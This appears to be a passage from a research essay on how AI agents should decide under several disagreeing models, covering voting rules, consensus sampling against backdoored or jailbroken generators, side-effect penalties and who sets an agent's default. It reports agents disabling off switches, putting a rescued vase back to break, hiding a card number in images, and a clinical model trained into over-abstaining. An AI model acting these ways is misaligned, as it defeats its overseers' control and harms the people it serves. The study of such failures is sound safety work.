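Models 1 and 3 rank A above B, models 1 and 2 rank B above C, and models 2 and 3 rank C above A. With a quorum of two out of three, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Another action always beats the current one, so an agent that treats its current action as its default would keep switching and incur any loss from switching each time. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same paradox in majority voting in the eighteenth century.

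Under unanimity, none of the three actions beats another, and the agent stays where it is. Unanimity can't produce a cycle, however many models or actions there are. Each step in a chain of unanimous preferences raises the expected value under every model, so a chain that returned to its start would give the starting action a higher value than itself.

How large must a quorum be to avoid the problem? Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, gives an exact answer. With T options and n voters, there is always an option that no other beats if and only if

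d > ((T − 1)/T) · n.

Counting votes shows why this is enough. A model's ranking has no cycle, so it can support at most T − 1 of the T steps in a cycle through all the options. The n models together supply at most n(T − 1) votes, while the cycle needs at least d votes for each step, or dT in all. If dT is larger than n(T − 1), the cycle can't form. An even smaller quorum is enough to rule out shorter cycles.

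With three models and three actions, the quorum has to exceed two, so all three models must agree. With twenty models, the smallest safe quorum is fourteen for three options, seventeen for five and nineteen for ten. A quorum of nineteen is safe for up to nineteen options, counting the default, but with twenty options only unanimity is safe.

Greenberg also covers choices of quantities, such as how much seed and water to use. If there are m quantities, the quorum must exceed mn/(m + 1), provided the possible choices form a compact convex set and each voter's preferences are continuous and convex. So an agent with twenty models also needs unanimity if it sets nineteen or more quantities at once.

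A theorem by the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, restated in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), explains the pattern. A group of models is winning if it is large enough to settle a comparison. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member common to all of them. An unbeaten option is certain to exist only if there are fewer options than this number. If a model belongs to every winning group, the number is infinite and that model has a veto. Freixas and Kurz point out in *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) that Greenberg's result on quorums comes down to computing this number.

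More sophisticated voting rules don't eliminate vetoes either. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, study every rule that avoids cycles and meets Kenneth Arrow's conditions. The rule must accept any rankings, respect unanimity and compare two options using only the rankings of those two. Under any such rule, when there are more options than voters, at least one voter can veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions.

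A designer can avoid cycles by using the quorum only to compare each option with a fixed default, then using another rule to choose among the options that pass. If the agent treats its latest action as the new default, cycles can occur again.

### Ignoring small losses

Quorum rules use only each model's ranking of the options. The models also forecast amounts in the same units of utility, so a designer can compare one model's loss with another's gain. The simplest way to use the amounts is to set a tolerance, say 0.2, and let the agent act if no model forecasts a greater loss. With that tolerance, the agent with twenty models adopts the plan. The farm agent, whose worst forecast for early planting is −0.5, would plant early if its tolerance were at least 0.5.

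On its own, this rule would also accept a plan that loses 0.1 under all twenty models. The designer needs a second condition, for instance that the average forecast is a gain. With that condition, the agent can't return to a plan it has abandoned, because every switch raises the average forecast.

Small losses can still add up. If an agent makes twenty switches that each lose 0.1 under the same model, every switch passes the test, but together they lose 2 under that model, ten times the tolerance. An agent that can divide a plan into steps could get almost any loss past the test this way. Measuring losses from a fixed starting point prevents this, because the total loss across all the steps must then stay within 0.2.

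A small expected loss may also hide a large possible one. The forecast of −0.1 could come from a 99.9% chance of gaining 5 and a 0.1% chance of losing 5,095. If those odds are right, the gamble is no worse than a certain loss of 0.1, since the payoffs are in utility. But if the true chance of disaster is 0.2%, the expected loss is 5.2. The designer can rely on a tolerance only as far as she trusts the models' estimates of rare events.

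### Giving the models weights

If the designer gives each of the twenty models equal weight and averages their forecasts, the plan is worth 4.745 more than the default. The twentieth model could then block it only by forecasting a loss of 95 or more. Averaging turns the agent into an ordinary expected-value maximiser whose single model is a mixture of the twenty.

Smooth ambiguity preferences, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, lie between averaging and maxmin. The value of an option x is

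V(x) = Σ μᵢ · φ(Eᵢ[x]),

where μᵢ is the weight of model i, Eᵢ[x] is the expected value of x under that model, and φ is an increasing function that flattens out as its input grows. Because of the flattening, a bad forecast lowers V by more than an equally good forecast raises it. One common choice is φ(v) = −e^(−av), where a larger a makes the agent more cautious. As a approaches zero the rule approaches averaging, and as a grows without limit it approaches maxmin.

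With a = 1 and equal weights, one of the twenty models can block the plan by forecasting a loss of about 3 or more. For a forecast of −0.1 to block it, a would have to be about 30. The table shows how the rules respond as the twentieth model's forecast gets worse while the other nineteen still forecast a gain of 5.

| Rule | Loss of 0.1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 10 | Loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
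| Unanimity | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Tolerance of 0.2 | Acts | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Smooth, a = 1 | Acts | Acts | Stays | Stays |
| Equal-weight average | Acts | Acts | Acts | Stays |
| Quorum of 19 | Acts | Acts | Acts | Acts |

The quorum does worst in the last column, where it ignores a possible loss twenty times as large as the possible gain. The smooth rule's results look sensible across the row, but it needs a weight for every model, and Bewley started from the premise that the chooser may have no basis for assigning one. The smooth rule also ranks every pair of options, so the agent no longer has a default to use when the weights are doubtful.

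In *Preferences with grades of indecisiveness*, Minardi and Savochkin (2015) measure how close the models are to unanimity. Their chooser grades, from 0 to 1, her confidence that one option is better than another, and the grade is the measure of the set of beliefs under which that option is better. If the farm agent spreads its measure evenly over forecasts from 0.3 to 0.6, early planting beats fallow with a grade of 0.89. A designer could let the agent act when the grade is at least 0.85. Like a quorum, though, this threshold does not account for the size of gains and losses, and it can produce cycles.

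Confidence can also determine which models can veto an action. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), preferences are indeterminate exactly when the chooser's confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. The theory represents confidence by nested sets of models, with larger sets for beliefs she holds more firmly. Higher stakes call for a larger set. For example, the farm agent might use forecasts from 0.4 to 0.5 for a trial plot and from 0.3 to 0.6 for the whole field. It would then plant early on the plot, where every model in the smaller set forecasts a gain, and leave the field fallow. An ordinary unanimity agent would treat the plot and the field the same way, because dividing every payoff by a hundred doesn't change how the actions rank under any model.

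This is an attractive way to loosen the veto, since a far-fetched model can still block grave decisions but not trivial ones. However, the stakes are hard to measure. If the agent decides separately on each of a hundred small plots, it ends up planting the whole field early, which it would have refused to do in a single decision. The designer therefore has to assess the stakes of the whole plan, and Hill offers several models with different definitions of the stakes.

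### Models from several experts

A designer often gets her models from more than one expert, and how she combines them determines whose objections count. In *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) require that if two separate groups of experts both prefer x to y, the combined group does too. They look for rules that meet this condition and give every group a single complete ranking based on weighted sums. If the experts' views are varied enough, all such rules have the same form. The designer sorts the experts into tiers, ignores everyone below the highest tier present, and takes a weighted average of the views in that tier. An expert who is alone in the top tier decides everything, and otherwise nobody has a veto. Requiring unanimity also meets the condition, but it leaves some pairs unranked.

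If each expert brings a whole set of models, the designer can combine the sets and keep every veto. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, propose something weaker. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform that is worth 30 in one state of the world and −70 in another, while the status quo is worth 0. Ann puts the chance of the good state between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reform is worth between −10 and 10 to her. Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, so the reform is worth at most −40 to him. Under an earlier rule from Eric Danan and colleagues, the group may adopt any set of probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. If it adopts 0.8 alone, it will approve a reform that neither Ann nor Bob approves.

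Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by requiring the group's set to include some weighted average of each pair of probabilities, one from Ann and one from Bob. If Ann and Bob value the outcomes alike and each has at least one model that counts against the reform, the group has one too. Bob's doubts alone don't guarantee this, because the rule would let the group side with Ann if 0.8 were her only probability.

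Some unanimous agreements should not count, because disagreements about facts and about values can cancel out. Suppose instead that the reform gives Ann 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, while Bob gets the reverse. If Ann gives the first state a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2, each expects to gain 10 from the reform, yet together they lose 40 in either state. Economists call this spurious unanimity. An agent that tests every set of values against every set of probabilities would detect it, because the reform has an expected value of −50 under Ann's payoffs and Bob's probabilities.

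In *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill (2026) tackles the same problem by combining the experts' confidence in their beliefs. The method generalises the usual weighted average of probabilities but avoids its spurious agreements. It can also give an expert more weight on subjects they know better, so a hydrologist's forecast could count heavily for rainfall and lightly for crop prices.

### Consensus sampling

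Language and image models assign a probability to every output they might produce. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use these probabilities to combine k models when some may be unsafe and nobody knows which. They are concerned with harms that people can't find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a security hole in a long program. The designer chooses a number s of models that she assumes to be safe, and a number of rounds R. The algorithm then works as follows:

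1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models assigns to that output.
3. Release the output with probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the mean of all k.
4. If it stays unreleased, start again, and abstain after R failed rounds.

Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 to an output. The mean of all three is 0.233. With s = 1, the third model has a veto because the lowest probability is 0, so the algorithm never releases the output. With s = 2, the mean of the two lowest is 0.15, and the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.15/0.233, or about 0.64.

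With s = 1 and a single round, the calculation is the same as for the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, where three models of a farmer left a 30% chance of asking. Setting s = 2 averages the two lowest probabilities for each action, which gives 0.55 for planting, 0.15 for millet and 0.10 for waiting. The chance of abstaining falls to 20%, and with three rounds it falls to 0.8%.

For any set of outputs someone might consider unsafe, the chance that the algorithm releases one is at most R times the average chance among the s models least likely to produce one. This is because the average of the s lowest probabilities for an output is never higher than the average for any fixed group of s models, and R rounds multiply the risk by at most R. If the two safest of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing malicious code, then with s = 2 and R = 10 the chance of releasing it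 is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model always produces malicious code.

The limit is only useful when the safe models very rarely fail. Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, suggests that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, might have a 5% chance of working on current models. A limit ten times that high gives little protection. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once, so the models fail together. The method is better suited to backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a model, because an attacker would have to plant one in more than k − s of the models.

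The algorithm can be safe in this sense without any agreement between the models, because it can always abstain, but it needs some agreement to give an answer. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap of the safe models by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each output and adding these up over all outputs. The overlap ranges from 0, for models with no outputs in common, to 1, for identical models. If a majority of the models are safe, more overlap means less abstention. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power of R. Getting that below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also multiplies the limit on risk by 44. Without a safe majority there is no such bound, and with s = 1 one hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain every time.

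Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two were ordinary copies of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 released none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because the third source put all its probability on its own picture. The two ordinary sources also overlapped completely, because they were the same model.

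The outputs of separately trained language models may overlap very little, especially in long answers, where small differences in things like punctuation can add up. Short answers with few possibilities, such as yes or no or a chemical formula, are more promising. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, less capable model write the final answer using hints from several large ones, but they leave this to future work.

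Repeated use also weakens the protection. With R rounds, a single output can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret beyond what the safe models would reveal. Three rounds allow two bits per output, so the 67-bit card number in the experiment could in principle leak across 34 outputs.

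## What the default is and who sets it

A unanimity agent follows its default whenever the models in its plausible set disagree. The farm agent's default was simple, because leaving a field fallow requires nothing from anyone. But many agents control something that is already moving, and "do nothing" can then mean several things.

The table shows what seven possible defaults would mean in three cases. In the first, an agent is driving a car towards a bend at 100 kilometres an hour. In the second, an agent controls the rate of a pump that is giving a hospital patient a drug to keep up her blood pressure. In the third, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end unless a robot lifts it off. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used the vase case to test ways of keeping agents from making unwanted changes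 to their surroundings.

| Default | Car | Drug infusion | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null action (no command at this step) | Runs straight on | Pump keeps its last rate or stops, depending on its design | Moves one step closer to the end |
| Starting state | Parked in the garage | No drug, low blood pressure | Intact, at the start of the belt |
| Course of events had the agent never acted | A person drives, or nobody does | A nurse sets the rate | Breaks |
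| Nothing from now on | Leaves the road | Last rate until the syringe is empty, or no drug | Breaks, unless the robot has already lifted it off |
| Current plan | Follows its route | Follows the dose schedule | Whatever the robot had planned |
| Mentor's policy | The driver takes over | A nurse decides | A worker decides |
| Designed safe stop | Slows down and pulls over | Holds an approved rate and sounds an alarm | The belt halts |

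The agent falls back on the default and also measures alternatives against it. The starting state can serve only the second purpose. No action can return a fast-moving car to its garage within a second, so a designer who chose the starting state as the default would still have to specify what the car does in the meantime.

### Sending no command

Krakovna and colleagues define the null action as one with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. That effect depends on the equipment the agent controls. When no command arrives, a pump delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure might keep its last rate, which holds her blood pressure steady, or stop, in which case it may collapse within minutes. If the pump were instead delivering an opioid painkiller that was slowing her breathing, continuing would be the dangerous default.

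The length of a step matters too. The car covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels less than 3 metres in a tenth of a second without a command. In five seconds without steering, it travels 139 metres and probably leaves the road.

A dangerous default also makes the unanimity rule less cautious, because more alternatives beat it. Suppose driving straight on is worth −1,000 under both of the car's plausible models. Braking hard is worth −10 under the first model and −300 under the second, in which a lorry is close behind. Swerving into a cycle lane is worth −200 under both. If driving straight on is the default, the agent may either brake or swerve, because both dominate the default and neither dominates the other. If braking were the default, the agent would brake, because swerving is worse under the first model. In general, if one default is worse than another under every model, any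 option that dominates the better default also dominates the worse one.

The null action can look safer than it is because a default that is often right can still fail in the cases the agent was built to handle. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026), an agent that ended every task immediately, without opening a patient's record, passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks in a clinical benchmark because many of the patients needed no intervention. Reinforcement learning on these tasks taught a model to abstain, and within 200 training steps it was failing every task that called for action. Limiting the no-action cases to one for each action case cut the do-nothing agent's score to 8.9%.

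### The starting state and the world without the agent

Experiments on side effects show how much the choice of baseline can change an agent's behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues train an agent on a task reward minus a penalty for changing the world:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the price of deviation. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

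The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. To test it, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world representing a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, nothing can restore the starting state, so a penalty based on that state gives the agent a reason to prevent the meal.

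Each design's score is an average over 20 runs, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as baseline, agents using two of the three measures of deviation scored 0 because they took the customer's food away. The third measure avoided this only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did. Similarly, a medical agent that tried to keep a patient close to her condition on admission would resist her recovery.

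Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. But the vase breaks in that world, so an agent rewarded for lifting it off the belt is then penalized at every step the vase stays whole. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back. Suppose the rescue earns a reward of 50 and each step of deviation from the baseline brings a penalty of 1. If 18 steps remain, an agent that keeps the vase safe ends with 32, while one that puts it back, so that it breaks three steps after the rescue, ends with 47.

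Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. With the never-acted baseline, five of the eight penalties they tried produced it, and a sixth sometimes did. The other two penalised only changes that the agent could not undo, so lifting the vase off incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on this test, so the penalties that led to offsetting caused the damage they were meant to prevent.

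A unanimity agent incurs no such penalty, but it could put the vase back for a different reason. Suppose its default is to return the world to the course it would have taken without the agent. The fee for rescuing the vase has value under every model, but under one model the vase itself is worthless. Rescuing the vase is better under every model than leaving it on the belt, so the agent lifts it off and collects the fee. Under the model in which the vase is worthless, keeping it safe is then no better than putting it back, so the agent follows its default and returns the vase to the belt, where it breaks.

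The world without the agent works better as a standard for judging an agent than as something for it to imitate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use it to define harm. Their baseline value, V∅, is the expected value of the course that events take if nobody deploys the agent, and anything lower counts as detrimental. To separate a broken vase from a disaster, they add an orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the value of a history unrelated to human preferences. In the game Minecraft, for instance, that could be a world of blocks in random positions where a city used to stand. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

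V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

The degree is roughly the share of existing and expected benefits that the agent destroys.

In an example on a 48-by-48 grid, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the good state people had already created, and 3.7 comes from the improvements they would go on to make. Freezing the world in its starting state would therefore lose nearly half the value of leaving people to carry on. The exact split depends on the example's assumptions, including a four-in-five chance at each step that people move the world closer to what they want.

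Marklund and colleagues expect events to go well without the agent in realistic cases, because people have shaped the world to suit themselves and evolution has adapted their preferences to it. They regard exceptions as contrived. Their view is plausible for the world as a whole, but exceptions are common in individual decisions. The vase breaks if the robot never acts, and a patient may die if nobody starts an infusion.

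### Doing nothing from this step on

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid offsetting by having the agent compare each action with doing nothing from the current state, a default called the stepwise inaction baseline. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The agent is penalized once for each change and never for doing nothing. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the vase safe under every penalty that used this baseline.

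Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about what keeps the world suited to people's goals. Using the starting state means assuming that the world is already arranged as it should be. Using the never-acted baseline means assuming that the processes under way at the start will arrange it well. Using the stepwise baseline means assuming that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people do when they work around a robot.

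Looking only one step ahead would miss delayed damage. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the robot did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two projected futures, one after the action and one after the null action, with the agent doing nothing further in either. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

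A default therefore has to specify what the agent does afterwards as well as what it does now. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Their penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, and here the only other goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, so disabling the switch at once and staying on for ever has a value of 250. Waiting one step has a value of 249 if the agent is free to disable the switch on the next one. The penalty for disabling it at once is then only 1, which is why the version of their agent that used this one-step comparison failed the shutdown test. If waiting means doing nothing on the next step too, the agent shuts down and the penalty is far larger.

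The agent can also have a reason to resist shutdown if the penalty counts only losses of ability. An agent that stays on can do more than one that has shut down, so avoiding shutdown incurs no penalty. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses to remove this incentive. Krakovna and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty, using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline. Agents disabled the off switch when the penalty counted only reductions in reachable states or achievable goals, but not when it counted every change.

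The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the same reasons, and compares the imagined values of acting and doing nothing. Its method penalises only harmful changes, so a system that uses it would need a separate safeguard against resisting shutdown.

Doing nothing is a bad default when it leads to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent stopped acting at almost any moment. Since the crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

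### Keeping to the current plan

In Bewley's theory the status quo is usually a plan, which may involve a lot of activity. A car can follow its route around a bend, and an infusion can follow its schedule, without departing from the status quo. Bewley gave three explanations of how a plan could be the status quo for someone who had already planned her whole life.

In the first version of inertia, the person begins with a plan that no other plan dominates. Then something happens that she had assigned a probability of zero. She keeps her plan unless a new one dominates it, and if she changes, the new plan becomes her status quo. For example, the infusion agent might plan to lower the dose over six hours and then learn that the hospital has a drug the agent had never considered. It switches only if every model forecasts a better result. Bewley sees nothing irrational in being surprised, as long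 as the person had no good reason to doubt the assumptions that turned out to be false.

This version is hard to apply to an agent with very broad models. If its models give at least a small probability to every possible event, nothing surprises it in Bewley's sense, and the rule never takes effect.

The second version covers new options that the person foresees. Each arrives at a known stage, and she can always decline to use it. She may plan to use an option only if, when it arrives, using it dominates declining it. Bewley proves that some undominated plan meets this condition if the payoffs from different options are additive and the uncertainties behind them are independent.

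Without independence, there may be no such plan. Suppose the farm agent, whose chance of a wet season runs from 0.3 to 0.6, expects to be offered two contracts, one after the other. The first pays 10 in a wet season and costs 6 in a dry one, and the second costs 6 in a wet season and pays 8 in a dry one. Together they pay 4 in a wet season and 2 in a dry one, so signing both dominates signing neither. But the first contract loses 1.2 on average at p = 0.3, and the second loses 0.4 at p = 0.6. Each fails the test when it arrives, so the only plan that meets the condition is to sign neither, and that plan is dominated.

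The third version starts from the fact that nobody can plan for everything. Bewley thinks a more powerful computer would not help, because people lack the imagination to list every possibility. They make approximate plans instead, and drop one only when they judge that they must do so to improve on it.

Approximate planning can leave a person worse off, as Bewley illustrates with insurance. A woman will earn either 3 or 5 later and can borrow against that income now. She puts the chance of the lower income between one sixth and one third, and each extra unit she spends adds less to her utility. If she ignores insurance when planning, borrowing 2 is an undominated plan. An insurer then offers her 2 units if her income is low in return for 1 if it is high. She refuses because the contract would lower her expected utility if the chance of a low income were one sixth. If she had allowed for the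 offer from the start, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to insure the extra amount, which would have been better at every probability in her range, however unlikely the offer was.

All three versions are rational, but Bewley admits that none is rationally required, since "it would be equally rational" to choose a plan that is incomparable with the initial position. He defends inertia on practical grounds, because it means fewer changes of plan and saves people from considering every new alternative. A designer who builds inertia into an agent therefore needs a reason of her own, such as making the agent more predictable.

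She also has to trust the plan. If the infusion agent has misread the patient's weight and planned twice the right dose, inertia keeps it on that dose until a correction is better under every model.

### Mentors and safe stops

The agent's default can be to hand the decision to a mentor or to do what it predicts she would have done. Handing over takes time. If a driver needs ten seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres before she has control, so the agent needs another default for those ten seconds. Predicting the mentor's action avoids this delay, but if nobody can write down her policy, the designer has to estimate it from records of her behaviour.

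A designed safe stop, which engineers have long built into machinery, can cover this gap. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so they come on if the pipe leaks. This default works even when the controller has failed, whereas a car that slows down and pulls over needs working sensors and steering. Stopping may create a new hazard, however. Driverless cars, for example, have blocked traffic by stopping in the road. For the infusion, no single stop is right for every drug.

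Software agents can often default to a milder version of an action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a scheme for insuring AI agents one action at a time, in which the default for each action is the alternative that commits the user to least while keeping the same intent. For example, the agent saves a draft instead of sending an email, prepares a payment for someone to approve instead of paying an invoice, and logs a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table.

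The toll of each action is then the risk of loss after the action minus the risk of loss after its default. Chen requires both calculations to assume the same behaviour afterwards, which avoids the confusion in the shutdown example. The agent starts with a risk budget and may take an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll is no more than the budget that remains. Otherwise the system blocks the action, carries out the default or asks a person.

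Chen also allows for several plausible models of the environment. The premium for an irreversible action is the largest increase in risk over the default under any of them, so it is zero only if no model gives the action a higher risk than the default. A single model can therefore give an action a high premium, but it doesn't rule the action out as it could in a unanimity agent. Chen proves theorems and leaves experiments to companion papers.

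The method depends on the agent being able to prepare an action without completing it, which an agent driving a car at speed cannot do. Even in an office, the least committing action can do harm. For instance, an agent might save an urgent safety warning as a draft that nobody opens until the next day.

### Who sets the default?

An agent's developer builds in a default, the business operating the agent may change it, and a user may ask for something different. A regulator may forbid some defaults. Under Bewley's first version of inertia, the agent's own earlier plan also becomes the default.

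Suppose the manufacturer wants the pump to stop when the agent can't decide, and the hospital wants it to keep running at its last rate. Requiring them to agree wouldn't settle this, because that rule would need its own default for when they disagree. Someone has to rank the parties or divide the decision between them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority: OpenAI's platform rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users (OpenAI, 2025). The platform rules are mostly prohibitions, on matters such as catastrophic risk and direct physical harm. Most of the rest of the Spec is default behaviours that developers and users can change, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

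If two platform-level principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction". For a chatbot, that could mean declining to answer. For an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database, inaction could mean stopping there, finishing the move or undoing it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that agents have to fill in details their instructions leave out, and asks them to control real-world side effects carefully as they do so. Someone still has to decide which of the three courses counts as having no side effects.

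A strict ranking can also give the decision to the party that knows least about the case. The manufacturer understands the pump, but the hospital knows which drug is in it and the nurse knows the patient. Dividing the decision uses this knowledge better. A regulator and the manufacturer could set a maximum rate and require an alarm. The hospital could then choose a default for each drug within those limits, and the nurse could adjust it for each patient.

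This arrangement fails if the limits rule out every default. The manufacturer might forbid the pump to run for more than an hour without contact from its controller, while the hospital forbids stopping the drug abruptly. If contact is lost for more than an hour, the pump has no permitted default. The hospital should check for this conflict before connecting a patient.

An operator can also gain from a bad default. Chen's toll is the difference between an action's risk and the default's risk, so an operator can lower it by choosing a default that is nearly as risky as the action. If an email to a customer has a risk of 8 and the default is a saved draft with a risk of 1, the toll is 7. If the operator could instead name an email to a different customer as the default, with a risk of 7.5, the toll would fall to 0.5. Chen therefore requires the contract to fix the default in advance, so that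 the operator can't choose it after seeing the toll. The same precaution makes sense for a unanimity agent, because an operator who can lower the value of the default can get a favoured action past the veto.

Fixing the default in advance is harder when it comes from the agent's own plan. If the agent can choose freely among incomparable plans, the one it picks becomes the default, perhaps without anyone else having reviewed it, and the agent then keeps to it unless every plausible model favours a change. One remedy is to let a plan become the default only after an authorised person has approved it, and to use a designed stop until then.

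### Is any default neutral?

Suppose the infusion agent can't tell whether the patient needs her drug or is having a bad reaction to it. The agent has one model for each possibility, and the table gives the value of three actions under each model.

| | She needs the drug | She is reacting to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rate | 10 | −50 |
| Stop the drug | −50 | 10 |
| Halve the rate and call a nurse | −2 | −3 |

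No action dominates another, so the agent carries out whichever one is its default. Whoever set the default has decided how to treat this patient, probably without ever having seen her. Calling any of the three actions "doing nothing" and treating it as neutral would be misleading. Keeping the rate looks passive on a pump that runs until someone stops it, but stopping looks passive on a pump that needs a confirmation every hour. The patient's prospects are the same on either pump, so this difference can't justify one default over the other.

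A defender of unanimity can accept this and reply that a default only has to be tolerable under every model, not neutral. If a designer decides that nothing below −5 is acceptable, halving the rate and calling a nurse is an acceptable default, and the other two actions aren't. The agent will replace that default only with an option that dominates it, so whatever the agent does will be worth at least −3 under both models. More generally, if the default is worth at least c under every model in the plausible set, so is any action the agent takes instead. The designer can use maxmin to look for such a default. Here it picks the action with a worst case of −3 over two with a worst case of −50. The agent can then use unanimity to decide when to depart from the default.

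This is a good answer to the charge that the rule is arbitrary, but the guarantee covers only the models in the plausible set. Someone must also choose the threshold, and an outcome tolerable for the hospital may not be tolerable for the patient. If people disagree about values as well as facts, the default has to meet the threshold under every pairing of a value function with a model.

There may also be no tolerable default. If no nurse is on duty, halving the rate might be worth −30 under both models. Maxmin would still choose it as the least bad of three unacceptable actions. The sensible response is not to use the agent on a ward without a nurse, and the hospital has to decide that before the agent starts work.

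When several defaults are tolerable, choosing among them still favours some people over others. Keeping the full rate for ten minutes while a nurse comes might be worth 1 if the patient needs the drug and −4 if she is reacting to it, so it also passes the threshold of −5. Compared with halving the rate, it is better for patients who need the drug and worse for those reacting to it. The difference is small for one patient, but a hospital that uses the same default for thousands of patients shifts a good deal of harm from one group to the other.

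The models can't determine what the default should be, so it matters who chooses it and how. A hospital can publish its default, explain it, hear objections from patients and change it. If the default is whatever an agent happened to plan that morning, patients have nobody to question about it.

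## Manipulating the agent by changing its default or making its models disagree

A unanimity agent keeps its default whenever its models disagree. Someone who wants to control it can therefore change the default or make the models disagree.

When the farm agent's forecasts range from 0.3 to 0.6, neither fallow nor early planting dominates the other, so the agent follows its default. Changing that default from fallow to early planting therefore makes it plant early, even though its forecasts and payoffs stay the same. The same change has no effect on a maxmin agent or an expected-value maximiser.

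People can be manipulated in a similar way. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an experiment in which Knetsch and Sinden gave each participant either a lottery ticket or two dollars, and later offered a swap. Very few people accepted, so what the experimenters first handed out largely determined who ended up with what. Behavioural economists usually explain such results by assuming that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this assumption makes it impossible to judge whether someone's decisions leave her better or worse off, and argues that fixed preferences could also explain the behaviour. The forum post *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Incomparability?* likewise suggests that people often find the two options incomparable. The farm agent certainly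 works this way, so an inspector who compared its models and payoffs before and after its default was changed would find no difference.

### What an installed default can achieve

Whoever sets the default can keep the agent at any undominated option, meaning one that no available alternative beats under every model. If the default is dominated, the agent switches to an option that beats it under every model. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley accepts that preferences alone don't predict what a person will do. They only narrow her choice to undominated options that she prefers to the status quo, and whoever sets the status quo can decide which undominated option she ends up with.

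The table shows which defaults the farm agent would keep, given different plausible sets and different options.

| Chance of a wet season | Only fallow and early planting available | Cover and millet also available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 only | Early planting | Cover |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Fallow or early planting | Cover or millet |
| 0 to 1 | Fallow or early planting | Early planting, cover or millet |

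An installer can't keep the agent at a bad default if an available alternative is better under every model. In the middle row, planting with cover beats early planting by at least 0.8 under every model, so the agent won't stay with early planting if cover is available. Adding models can remove this protection. Cover and early planting are both worth 10 if the season is certain to be wet, so adding a model with p = 1 stops cover from dominating. A designer who adds models to keep the agent at a good default therefore also makes it harder for the agent to leave a bad one.

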